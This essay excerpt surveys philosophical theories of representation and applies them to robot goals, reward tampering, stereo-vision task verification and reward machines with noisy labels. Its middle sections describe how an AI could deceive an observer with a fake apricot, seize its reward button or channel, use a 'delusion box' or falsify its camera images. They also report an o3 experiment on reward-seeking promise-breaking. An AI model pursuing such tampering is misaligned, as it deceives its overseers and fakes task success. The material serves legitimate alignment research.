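Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. For him, one thing indicates another if, under the right background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells too. If a creature comes to use a state because it indicates food, the state can keep the function of indicating food even when something else sets it off.

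Dretske himself found a difficulty with defining error by function. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured magnets that did both, so it doesn't settle which is their function.

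Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that its state could not represent a fixed list of cues. Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which leaves a fixed list. For a robot, the list is complete as soon as its makers stop training the network. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition for having content.

Ruth Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system fed its ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the state represents frog food. A frog that snaps at an inedible speck is therefore in error. Critics object that this makes the content too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow could also have made a snap harmful, so the state might have to represent healthy food with no crow nearby.

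Pietroski objected to Millikan's account with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives these colour-blind creatures a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to find it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf in the valley. Natural selection favoured the mutation only because it protected them. On Millikan's account, the state therefore represents an area with fewer snorf, although the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could not think of something as food, because nutritional value is invisible.

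Karen Neander gives the opposite answer. She holds that a perceptual state represents what natural selection favoured the perceptual system for responding to. The frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. On this account, their state represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that swallows an inedible speck has seen it correctly. A frog can still misperceive, as when one with brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

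These accounts also differ about the kitchen robot, if we assume that training gives its states functions:

| Account | What the frog's state represents | What the robot's "mug" state represents | Is taking the red bowl for a mug an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes the state | anything that sets it off | mug or bowl | no |
| Dretske | unsettled between prey and its visible signs | unsettled between mugs and the cues for them | unsettled |
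| Millikan | frog food | whatever had to be there for training to favour the movement | yes, if that was a mug |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | the visible features that training favoured responding to | only if the bowl lacks those features |

Fodor argued that selection cannot settle the matter. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide where frogs live, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive. According to the encyclopedia entry, this reply is not enough for the frog, because the frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both properties contributed. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus among philosophers that no proposed solution is convincing.

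### What a training history would settle

A robot's network has no biological ancestors, but many of these philosophers accept learning as a source of functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that the function of a network's weights (its adjustable numerical settings) depends on how they helped to reduce the error score during training. It also notes that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights towards a lower score. This difference seems unimportant here, since in both cases a feature is present because of what it did.

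The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback among the processes that can give a state its content. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, by his standard, an outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produced it. For a robot trained by reinforcement learning, the successful outcomes are the kind that earned reward.

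If content depends on history, a thing without a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact copy of a person. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report Shea's view that the copy's states would have no settled content at first but could acquire it as the copy learned from feedback. Unlike a trained robot, which has a history of its own, Alexander's robot never learns, so any function its "blue" state has must come from its designers.

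Whether a machine has a goal may also depend on how it was trained. Butlin, in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because this training is sensitive to what a system's outputs achieve, and that systems trained by supervised learning are not agents. Supervised learning adjusts a network to match given answers. Imitation learning is one form of it, so Butlin's conclusion would seem to exclude robots trained that way. Such a robot might have states that represent mugs but no goal of its own.

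Suppose a kitchen robot does learn from reward, always with the instruction "put the mug in the sink". We can compare three descriptions of what its "mug" state might represent by checking whether each is true of the object it moved:

| Training scene | A mug? | A red rounded thing? | What the trainer rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves a red mug and gets a reward | yes | yes | yes |
| It moves a red bowl and gets nothing | no | yes | no |
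| It moves a white mug and gets a reward | yes | no | yes |
| It moves a red bowl and gets a reward by mistake | no | yes | yes |

If every scene is like the first, the three descriptions fit equally well, and the history gives no reason to call choosing the red bowl a mistake. Scenes with unrewarded red bowls or rewarded white mugs would count against "red rounded thing". Only an error in the rewards would distinguish "mug" from "what the trainer rewarded", and it would support the latter.

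Varied scenes do not remove every ambiguity. Neander describes a gene in antelopes that changed the shape of their haemoglobin, so they absorbed more oxygen, could live on higher ground, reached better pasture and had more young. Natural selection favoured the gene because of all these effects. The robot's training also works through a series of steps. The network responds to a shape, the gripper closes on the mug, the mug reaches the sink, and the reward reinforces the response. Every step helped to produce the finished network.

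If we identify the robot's goal as the outcome common to all reinforced movements, the answer will always be reward. The same approach might imply that the frog's state represents whatever helps frogs to reproduce. Neander's account avoids this because the robot's vision does not detect reward. But her account may also rule out "mug", if the robot's vision responds only to redness and roundness.

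A similar ambiguity arises in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), which uses no theory of representation. The paper treats training as a process that strengthens or weakens parts of a network's computation according to the behaviour they cause. One of its examples is a routine that grabs trash whenever a classifier detects trash near the centre of the image, much like Alexander's program. The paper contrasts such routines with motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI believes will lead to some result.

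An AI can earn the highest possible reward in training by seeking reward, by seeking some later result that requires doing well in training, or by following a patchwork of separate drives. Which of these appears therefore depends on other influences, such as how simple each is to encode and what the network learned before reinforcement learning began. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the AI is in use.

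An engineer can investigate those other influences by examining the finished network. Landau and Keren recommend studying both what triggers a state and what later parts of the network do with it. In the kitchen, the engineer could show the robot a red mug with its handle hidden, a white mug and a red bowl, and record whether the "mug" state appears and whether the arm responds. If the state appears equally for the red mug and the red bowl but never for the white mug, "red rounded thing" predicts the robot's behaviour better than "mug", whatever its trainers intended.

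That would still not show that the robot did what it was for. According to the encyclopedia entry, an artifact can also get a function from what its designer or user meant it to do, as a trackpad has the function of moving a cursor. By this standard, Alexander's robot malfunctions when it shoots a hologram if its builders meant it to shoot terrorists, and the kitchen robot malfunctions when it moves the bowl. Such functions depend on human intentions, so they cannot explain how anything comes to represent something in the first place. They also do not refute Alexander's fifth premise, because the goal still belongs to the builders. But they give the kitchen robot's owner grounds for calling it a mistake to move the bowl, even if the robot's training never determined what a mug was.

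## Goals about the world and goals about the image

The kitchen robot's owner wants a mug in the sink, but the robot learns about the sink only through its cameras. A designer can give the robot a world goal, which specifies the true state of the kitchen, or an image goal, which specifies what the cameras should register. The two are easy to confuse. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner whose goal is formally a state of the world, but the planner never observes that state. A neural network converts a picture of the goal into a list of numbers, and the planner scores each plan by the numbers it predicts for the plan's end. If the network gave the same numbers for a mug in the sink and a bowl in the sink, the planner would score the two outcomes equally.

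### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an example in which people want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives video of the room, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as the observer presses the button only for real apricots, an AI that learns to earn the reward also learns to put apricots on the plate.

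A more capable AI has other ways to earn the reward:

- It can make a fake apricot that deceives the observer.
- It can take over the button.
- It can change what reaches it when someone presses the button.
- It can take over the channel that carries the reward.

In each case the AI gets the signal without the apricot. Arbital concludes that if an agent's goal is a simple function of its inputs, the goal will stop matching what people want once the agent is advanced enough.

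Arbital also proposes a simplified version that researchers could program. Variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the room, and $E_1 = 1$ means that an apricot is on the plate. At first, the reward equals $E_1$, and limits on the AI's actions keep some of the other variables at zero. After the experimenters lift the limits, the AI can earn a reward without an apricot by giving those variables certain values, which is easier than putting an apricot on the plate. Suppose one of them, $E_9$, indicates whether a plastic apricot is on the plate. Since $E_9$ was always zero in training, "an apricot is on the plate" and "a real or plastic apricot is on the plate" fit every reward equally well. The kitchen robot's training history also didn't distinguish mugs from red rounded things, but someone else has to set up a scene that separates those two, while this AI can create the distinguishing scene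 itself.

A successful AI would use its new freedom to get real apricots onto plates more effectively, so switching off its learning doesn't count as a solution. The AI must also be able to fake its camera image, for example by placing a screen in front of the lens. Otherwise an AI that had only learned to seek apricot images would pass the test, because it could get those images only from real apricots.

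### Pointing at a cause of the image

One proposal is to give the AI a goal about the hidden cause of its camera images. According to Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, an AI shown a strawberry should learn that a strawberry caused the image, not that the pattern of pixels is a strawberry. An AI that learned the pattern might pursue its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry up to its webcam.

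A goal about the world has to refer to something in the AI's model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of new goals must have learned how its environment works. Finding what represents the apricot in that learned model is a separate problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) describes causal representation learning, a field that studies when a system can recover hidden variables from raw observations.

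Even a perfect model does not determine which cause the AI should pursue. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines one person placing objects on a pedestal and another pressing a button whenever the object looks like a strawberry. The strawberry affects what the second person sees, which affects her judgement, which affects whether she presses the button. People mean the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but its training labels record button presses.

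Yudkowsky argues that events later in this chain predict the labels better, provided the AI understands them. Suppose the second person slips and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. That label fits "whatever gets the button pressed" but not "strawberry". If ten labels in a thousand are wrong, "strawberry" predicts 990 labels and "button pressed" predicts all 1,000. Experiments by the AI would make the problem worse, because if it made a plastic strawberry to find out whether that counted, the second person would press the button and give the AI evidence that it did.

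The argument assumes that the AI settles on whichever concept best predicts the labels. Yudkowsky suggests that designers could try to prevent this by making the AI keep what it knows about the person separate from what it knows about the strawberry, or by capping the complexity of its strawberry concept once the concept works well. He worries that a capable AI would get around such rules by attributing to the strawberry very complicated properties that amount to a model of the person.

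Some evidence from language models suggests that training can shift them towards doing what they believe the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks, and another on documents in which it rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise to finish it. With a version from late in training, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

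The late version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all, so training doesn't necessarily have this effect.

A goal can also be about the world and still be wrong. *Reward button alignment* predicts that an AI that could watch people press its reward button would come to want the button pressed. This goal is about a physical event rather than an image, but an AI that had it would try to take over the button as soon as it could.

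Arbital also considers training the AI not to interfere with its reward. As the experimenters gradually expand what the AI can do, an extra signal marks the rewards it obtained by cheating. They later switch the signal off and see whether the AI still avoids new ways to cheat. Yudkowsky comments that this approach is closer to something researchers could try, but that the AI might learn to avoid only its own interference. He has more hope that an AI aimed at the right cause would keep producing apricots even if somebody else tampered with the button.

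### Innocent and exploited misperception

If the kitchen robot's goal was about the mug, it moved the bowl only because it mistook the bowl for the mug, which is innocent misperception. In exploited misperception, the observer is the one who misperceives. For example, an AI may put a plastic apricot on the plate, knowing it is plastic, because the observer can't tell. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* notes that people are happy with their idea of a strawberry as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them.

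Better vision reduces innocent mistakes, but it may also give an exploiting agent a better idea of what will fool the observer. Test results are also less informative about exploitation than about innocent mistakes. If a robot's cameras confuse bowls with mugs in 1% of kitchens, a robot that errs innocently will fail in about 1% of kitchens, but one that pursues the image of a mug in the sink could fail in every kitchen where setting up the confusion is easier than moving the mug.

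An agent can also exploit its own sensors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines tampering with the input to a reward as changing how observations relate to the facts that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. Turning the camera also changes that relation, but within the intended range. The definition has to mention the facts that matter for the task because a camera with a photograph placed in front of it still records the photograph accurately.

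### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would exploit their own sensors if they could. They placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's inputs, which converts the world's observation $o^e$ into the observation the agent receives, $o = d(o^e)$. The agent chooses the function $d$. At first $d$ leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent could replace it with a function that always returns a picture of a mug in the sink.

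Ring and Orseau consider idealised agents that learn about their environment and plan perfectly. One of these agents has a goal that depends on its observations alone, which makes it an image goal. Reaching the goal *n* steps from now is worth $2^{-n}$, so the agent prefers to be quick. Suppose that three camera frames of a mug in the sink would satisfy the goal, and that actually moving the mug would take ten steps. If the agent gives probability *p* to the existence of the box, trying the box is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-3}$, while moving the mug is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore use the box once

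$$p > \frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-3}} = \frac{1}{128}$$

A probability of less than 1% is enough.

A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it uses the box to set the reward to its maximum of 1. If it can earn an average reward of $\bar{r}$ without the box, it switches to the box by the time *p* exceeds $1/(2-\bar{r})$, which is about 83% for an average reward of 0.8. An agent that values correct predictions uses the box to make its observations predictable. Ring and Orseau expect only an agent that seeks knowledge to avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from an image it programmed itself. They present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

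Alexander remarked that a robot trying to see less blue would shoot its own camera, which is a crude version of the same strategy. The robot would be worse off if it needed the camera for anything else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent has some reason to keep its images accurate if it uses the same images to act and to earn reward. If the reward comes from a separate camera, the agent can falsify that camera's images without losing any information it needs.

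### Scoring the agent's model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed basing an agent's goal on its model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness from that belief. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them.

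An agent of this kind first learns a model *q* from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then scores each possible history *z* of the model's hidden states and weights the scores by probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

If the kitchen robot gets 1 point for a mug in the sink, its score is the probability that the mug is there, given everything the robot has done and seen. Its past actions matter because a robot with a record of switching on a false image can discount that image.

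One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would not use the delusion box. In the example, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new setting at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is certain on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

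This reason for watching depends on the world being unpredictable, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model could stop looking without losing anything. The goal must also match something in the learned model. If a designer makes John Smith's health the goal and the model contains no such person, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two examples but does not prove that it works in general.

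*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a similar result for goals that depend only on the state of the world behind the sensors. But it warns that an agent learning its goal from evidence could shift that evidence towards easier goals.

A goal of this kind does not correct innocent mistakes. Wei Dai's robot had such a goal, since it counted blue cells in its own model, but it still kept firing at the hologram. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. The kitchen robot with the swapped labels would likewise give itself a full score for putting the bowl in the sink.

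Past observations can help if the agent saw clearly at some point. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that earns reward for each diamond it observes in a goal area and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If its reward depends on its beliefs instead, the fake diamonds need not fool it, because it saw the real ones earlier and can clear its view again.

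However, the reward function has to match how the agent encodes those beliefs. One version of the agent might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would then encourage the opposite behaviour in the retrained one.

Beliefs also can't contain information that is missing from the agent's history. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, treat the designer's goal as a function of the world's states and the agent's goal as a function of its actions and observations. To compare the two, they replace the designer's goal with its expected value given the agent's history. Suppose the robot's history leaves a 90% chance that the red thing in the sink is the mug. If the designer's goal gives 1 point for having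 the mug in the sink, its expected value is 0.9. A robot that always scores its history by this expected value counts as perfectly aligned, even though the mug is still on the counter in one such case out of ten.

### When images can settle whether a task is done

More than a decade before Hibbard's paper, control engineers studied when a robot can be certain from its images that it has completed a task. In *What Tasks Can Be Performed with an Uncalibrated Stereo Vision System?*, Hespanha, Dodds and colleagues (1999) answered this for a robot with two cameras but only an imprecise model of them.

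In their notation, *f* is a list of points in the scene, such as the tip of a gripper and the corner of a box. A *task* is a function *T* that equals 0 when the points are arranged as desired and 1 otherwise, so $T(f) = 0$ is a world goal. The cameras *C* turn the points into a measurement $y = C(f)$, which gives the position of every point in both images. An *encoding* *E* is a function of the measurement alone, so $E(y) = 0$ is an image goal. The designer does not know the cameras exactly, so *C* could be any member of a set $\mathcal{C}$ of possible camera pairs.

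An encoding *verifies* a task if

$$T(f) = 0 \iff E(C(f)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } f \text{ and every } C \in \mathcal{C}$$

This means the image goal and the world goal agree for every arrangement of the points and every camera pair the robot might have. A task is *decidable* if some encoding verifies it.

Lemma 2 of the paper gives the exact condition. A task is decidable if and only if, for every two arrangements *f* and *g* and every two possible camera pairs $C_1$ and $C_2$,

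$$C_1(f) = C_2(g) \implies T(f) = T(g)$$

If two arrangements could produce the same measurement, the task must be complete in both or incomplete in both.

To prove this, suppose first that some encoding verifies the task and that two arrangements produce the same measurement. The encoding depends only on the measurement, so it gives the same answer for both arrangements, and the task must have the same value in both. Now suppose instead that the condition holds. For each measurement, we can choose any arrangement that could have produced it and let the encoding return the value of *T* for that arrangement. It doesn't matter which arrangement we choose, because the condition guarantees that they all have the same value. (For measurements that no arrangement could produce, the encoding returns 1.)

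The lemma assumes noise-free measurements. It also concerns only whether a robot can check a task, not whether it can carry the task out.

### Which tasks survive poor calibration

A robot can verify some tasks even if its designer's model of the cameras is badly wrong. To plug in an electrical connector, for example, a robot can bring three points on the plug together with three points on the socket. Hespanha and colleagues show that a task that depends only on whether points coincide is decidable for any *injective* set of cameras, meaning one that never gives two different points the same measurement. One ordinary camera is not injective, because all the points along a line of sight appear at the same spot in the image. A second camera in a different place can usually tell them apart.

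Suppose a point $f_1$ on the plug and a point $f_2$ on the socket coincide. Another scene, with points $g_1$ and $g_2$ and different cameras, happens to give the same measurement. Then

$$C_2(g_1) = C_1(f_1) = C_1(f_2) = C_2(g_2)$$

Since $C_2$ is injective, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the same point, so the plug and the socket touch there in the other scene too. Similar reasoning covers points that are apart. This holds even if the lens distorts the image, provided that it keeps different points distinct. The robot only has to check whether the two points have the same position in both images.

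Other tasks require some knowledge of the cameras. For a *weakly calibrated* pair of cameras, the designer knows which positions in one image can match a given position in the other. This is enough to reconstruct the scene up to a *projective transformation*, which keeps straight lines straight but can change lengths and angles. Hespanha and colleagues prove that a weakly calibrated pair can decide a task if and only if the task is *projectively invariant*, meaning that no projective transformation changes its value. A robot with such a pair can verify that it has lined up a screwdriver with a screw, because that requires only that four points lie on one line.

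The same robot can't verify that a point is on the line between two others and equidistant from them. Suppose the points are at 0, 1 and 2 along a line, and apply the projective transformation

$$x \mapsto \frac{3x}{x+1}$$

The end points stay at 0 and 2, but the middle point moves from 1 to 1.5. Two camera pairs with the same weak calibration could give the same measurement for both arrangements, even though the middle point is halfway between the end points only in the first. By the lemma, the task is undecidable.

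A robot whose two cameras lack even weak calibration can't always tell whether three points lie on a line. If the points and the optical centres of both cameras lie in one plane, a bent arrangement can look straight. The robot can still check whether the points lie on a line if it avoids such positions. It has no similar way to check whether four points lie in one plane, unless the designer adds other restrictions on the scene.

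### Image-based and position-based control

Engineers also choose how a robot uses its measurements. In *position-based control*, the robot uses an estimated camera model to convert the measurements into positions in the room, then works out its movements from those positions. In *image-based control*, it works directly from the measurements, for instance by reducing the gap between its gripper tip and a handle in both images. An image-based robot can still achieve a goal about the world. If its encoding verifies the task, reducing the encoding to zero completes the task.

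Position-based control lets a designer state any task in ordinary terms, such as moving 3 centimetres along a line. But if the camera model is inaccurate, the task may appear complete in the robot's reconstruction of the scene when the robot has actually missed its target.

Position-based control can also fail at a task even when the images are enough to tell whether the task is done. Suppose two sensors should always give equal readings, and a program has to recover the true value from them. If the readings are 4 and 6, a program that uses only the first sensor returns 4, and one that averages both returns 5, though both programs are correct whenever the readings agree. Something similar happens in a position-based robot when no scene could have produced its measurements under its camera model. Its reconstruction of the scene then depends on the method it uses, and three points that lie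 on a line may not do so in the reconstruction.

Hespanha and colleagues conclude that image-based control can verify every decidable task, while basic position-based control can verify only some of them. This advantage comes partly from their definitions, since they count every encoding as image-based, including those that use position-based control. They also propose interpreting each measurement only with a camera model that could have produced it, which lets a robot that reconstructs positions verify every decidable task too.

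### When two objects look the same

Hespanha and colleagues assume that the cameras are injective and that the robot knows which point in the image belongs to which object. Look-alike objects break these assumptions. If we describe objects by type as well as position, a camera that can't distinguish a mug from a bowl gives both the same measurement. Applying Lemma 2 to the red mug and the red bowl therefore extends the paper. The proof about coinciding points no longer works because it relies on injective cameras. The proof of Lemma 2 doesn't need that assumption, so its condition still applies: a task is decidable only if it has the same value in any two kitchens that could look the same.

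| Kitchen | What the cameras register | Is the mug in the sink? | Is a red vessel in the sink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the sink, bowl on the counter | one red shape in the sink, one on the counter | yes | yes |
| Bowl in the sink, mug on the counter | one red shape in the sink, one on the counter | no | yes |
| Both on the counter | two red shapes on the counter | no | no |

The cameras record the same images in the top two kitchens, but the mug is in the sink in only one of them. No encoding can verify "the mug is in the sink" from these images, however good the robot's software is. A reward model that scores the robot from the same images can't verify it either.

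Tampering also fits this condition. Suppose a robot can make its cameras show a mug in the sink regardless of what the kitchen contains. Some of the possible cameras then give the same measurement for every kitchen, so the robot can't use its images to verify any task that is complete in some kitchens and incomplete in others.

One remedy is to give the robot richer observations. A camera on the other side of the sink might show the mug's handle, which would make the top two kitchens look different. The robot could also pick the object up and turn it around. Its measurement would then include its whole history of images and actions, and the task would be decidable if that history always determined whether the mug ended up in the sink. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving a reward only when the history makes it clear that the agent has completed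 the task. A robot with that reward would have a reason to turn the object until the handle was visible.

Extra information can help with distances too. Suppose the robot has to place a cup in the middle of a rectangular tray and can see all four corners. The diagonals of a rectangle cross at its centre, and ordinary cameras keep straight lines straight, so the robot can draw the diagonals in each image and move the cup to where they cross. This works unless one of the cameras is level with the tray, because all four corners would then appear on one line.

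Giving an agent richer observations helps more with innocent mistakes than with mistakes the agent exploits. According to Arbital, if a designer adds a signal to reveal tampering, a sufficiently advanced agent will eventually be able to interfere with that signal too. A second camera might stop the kitchen robot from confusing the bowl with the mug, but a robot whose goal was to obtain certain images could learn to falsify the images from both cameras.

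The other remedy is to weaken the goal until it is either true in all the kitchens that look alike or false in all of them. "A red vessel is in the sink" meets this condition, so the robot can verify it without a new camera. That may be enough if the owner wants both dishes washed. If she asked for the mug because she wants to drink from it, the robot can correctly report success while the mug is still dirty on the counter. A designer who can't improve the cameras and won't weaken the goal has to accept uncertainty about whether the goal has been met, as with the mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from pyrite.

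## Task specifications with uncertain object labels

A designer has to specify a robot's goal even when it is uncertain whether the robot has met it. In formal specification languages, a formula or a small state machine states the goal using symbols such as "the robot holds gold", and a separate rule determines which symbols are true in each situation. A robot that mistakes pyrite for gold is wrong about which symbols are true, but its goal need not change.

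### Goals written in symbols

*Linear temporal logic* builds goals from symbols that are true or false at each moment. Besides "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬), it has operators for time. "Eventually", written ◇, requires something to be true now or later. "Until", written U, requires one thing to stay true up to the moment when another becomes true. For the kitchen robot, a designer could write

$$\Diamond\,(\text{holds mug} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{mug in sink})$$

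This specification requires the robot to hold the mug at some point and the mug to be in the sink then or later. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) has a longer task that includes visiting region B before region C. The formula for that part is ¬C U B, which means the robot must stay out of C until it reaches B.

The labelling function connects the symbols to the world. It takes the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returns the set of symbols that are true of that step:

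$$\mathcal{L}: S \times A \times S \to 2^{AP}$$

Here *AP* is the set of symbols and $2^{AP}$ is the set of all its subsets. Some researchers call the labelling function a symbol grounding function, as in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025). The same formula can specify a different goal if the labelling function changes. If the function makes "mug in sink" true whenever any red vessel is in the sink, then putting a red bowl there satisfies the formula as well as putting the mug there does.

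A *reward machine* assigns rewards based on the labels. Its finite set of states serves as a memory of what the agent has done so far. One is the starting state, and some others end the task. A transition function $\delta_u$ maps the machine's current state and the latest labels to its next state, and a reward function $\delta_r$ maps the same inputs to a reward.

In the gold-mining task, a robot on a small grid must dig up at least one chunk of gold and deliver it to a depot in the bottom-left cell. The symbol "gold" is true when the robot digs in one of the four rightmost cells, and "depot" is true when it stands at the depot. Two other cells contain pyrite. In the version from Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, reaching the depot ends the task with or without gold, which gives this machine:

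| Machine's state | True symbol | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gold yet | gold | has gold | 0 |
| no gold yet | depot | end | 0 |
| no gold yet | neither | no gold yet | 0 |
| has gold | depot | end | 1 |
| has gold | gold or neither | has gold | 0 |

The robot's position and the machine's state together determine the reward. Position alone is not enough because the depot gives a reward only if the robot dug up gold earlier. If the robot were given both, it could follow a simple policy of looking for gold in the first state and heading for the depot in the second.

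### A goal defined by the true labels

In most work on reward machines, the agent can consult the labelling function. In Li and colleagues' 2024 framework, the true labelling function determines the reward, but the agent has only an *abstraction model*, which makes estimates from the agent's past observations and actions. This model could be a pretrained neural network, a sensor or a classifier, and it can be wrong. The mining robot's model gives each cell a probability of containing gold, including 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other.

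This is a world goal, and it need not be decidable in Hespanha and colleagues' sense, so the robot may never be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

Li and colleagues prove three theorems about this framework. In Theorem 4.1, they show that the problem is equivalent to an ordinary partially observable one whose hidden state combines the state of the world with the true state of the reward machine. Equivalent here means that the policies for the two problems match one to one, with the same behaviour and expected reward. Whether the robot has gold is then another fact about the world that the robot may not be able to see.

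By Theorem 4.2, swapping one abstraction model for another also gives an equivalent problem. A robot with a bad model can still act exactly as a robot with a good model would. The good model calculates its guesses from the history of observations and actions, and the robot with the bad model has access to the same kind of history. Its policy could therefore include the good model's calculation and ignore the bad model. The reverse also holds, so both robots have the same behaviours available and the same best behaviour.

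The quality of the perception model therefore doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the kitchen robot's images show the difference between the mug and the bowl, but its vision system has swapped the labels. The optimal policy is still to move the mug. The swapped labels make that policy harder to find, but they don't change the goal, so moving the bowl is still an error.

"Optimal" here means following the best of all possible rules for turning histories into actions, including rules the robot could not work out from what it knows. The theorem also applies only when the models being compared process the same observations. Although a better classifier leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, a better camera can change it by giving the robot new information.

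Theorem 4.3 describes the effect of letting the agent see the true labels after each action. This doesn't change the optimal behaviour of an agent that already observes the full state, because the labels depend only on things it has observed. It may change the optimal behaviour if the agent observes only part of the state. Li and colleagues give the example of a world that is permanently in one of two equally likely states, which look identical. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other gives a reward of 1 in the second. Without labels, the agent can only guess, and it gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. If it can see a label that is true in only one of the states, it knows which state it is in after its first action and can get a reward of 1 on every later step.

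The mining robot falls under the first case because it observes its position and the gold never moves. An optimal policy would go straight to real gold. If the robot digs up pyrite instead, the problem is in how it learned or what it kept track of, since the goal and the observations allow it to do better.

### Three ways to track progress

Li and colleagues have one module estimate the machine's current state and another choose actions using that estimate. Learning a policy directly from the agent's whole history is slow because it ignores the structure of the task. They compare three ways of estimating the state.

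*Naive* inference treats the model's best guess about the labels as true and updates the machine's state accordingly. The mining robot counts a dig as gold if it gave the cell at least a 50% chance of being gold. After digging at the pyrite cell that it gave a 60% chance, it treats having gold as certain. Each estimate builds on the last, so the mistake carries forward.

*Independent Belief Updating* keeps a probability for every state of the machine. At each step it calculates

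$$\tilde{u}_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma} \mathbb{1}\big[\delta_u(u', \sigma) = u\big]\; \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u')\; \mathcal{M}(h_t)(\sigma)$$

The sum runs over every earlier state $u'$ and every set of labels $\sigma$. The bracketed term is 1 if those labels would move the machine from $u'$ to $u$, and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are the probability that the machine was in $u'$ and the probability that the model $\mathcal{M}$ gives to those labels after the history $h_t$.

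*Temporal Dependency Modelling* predicts the probability of each machine state from the whole history, without the separate labels. An engineer can train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to make this prediction using recorded histories and their true machine states.

Li and colleagues call a method *consistent* if, with an ideal abstraction model, it would always give the correct probability of each machine state:

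| Method | Consistent when the agent sees the full state | Consistent when it sees only part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | yes | not in general |
| Independent Belief Updating | yes | not in general |
| Temporal Dependency Modelling | yes | yes |

Naive inference fails in the last column because it can express only certainty, and the correct probability might be 50%. Independent Belief Updating fails because it cannot correct an earlier estimate when new evidence contradicts it. Suppose a robot digs up a chunk that has a 50% chance of being gold, then gets a clear view of it and sees pyrite. The correct probability that the robot has gold drops to zero, but the method's estimate can never fall below 50% because the reward machine has no transition from "has gold" to "no gold yet".

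Consistency does not indicate how well a method performs with a flawed model. The mining robot observes its full state, so all three methods are consistent for it, yet Naive inference still misidentifies the pyrite as gold.

### Repeated digs in the same cell

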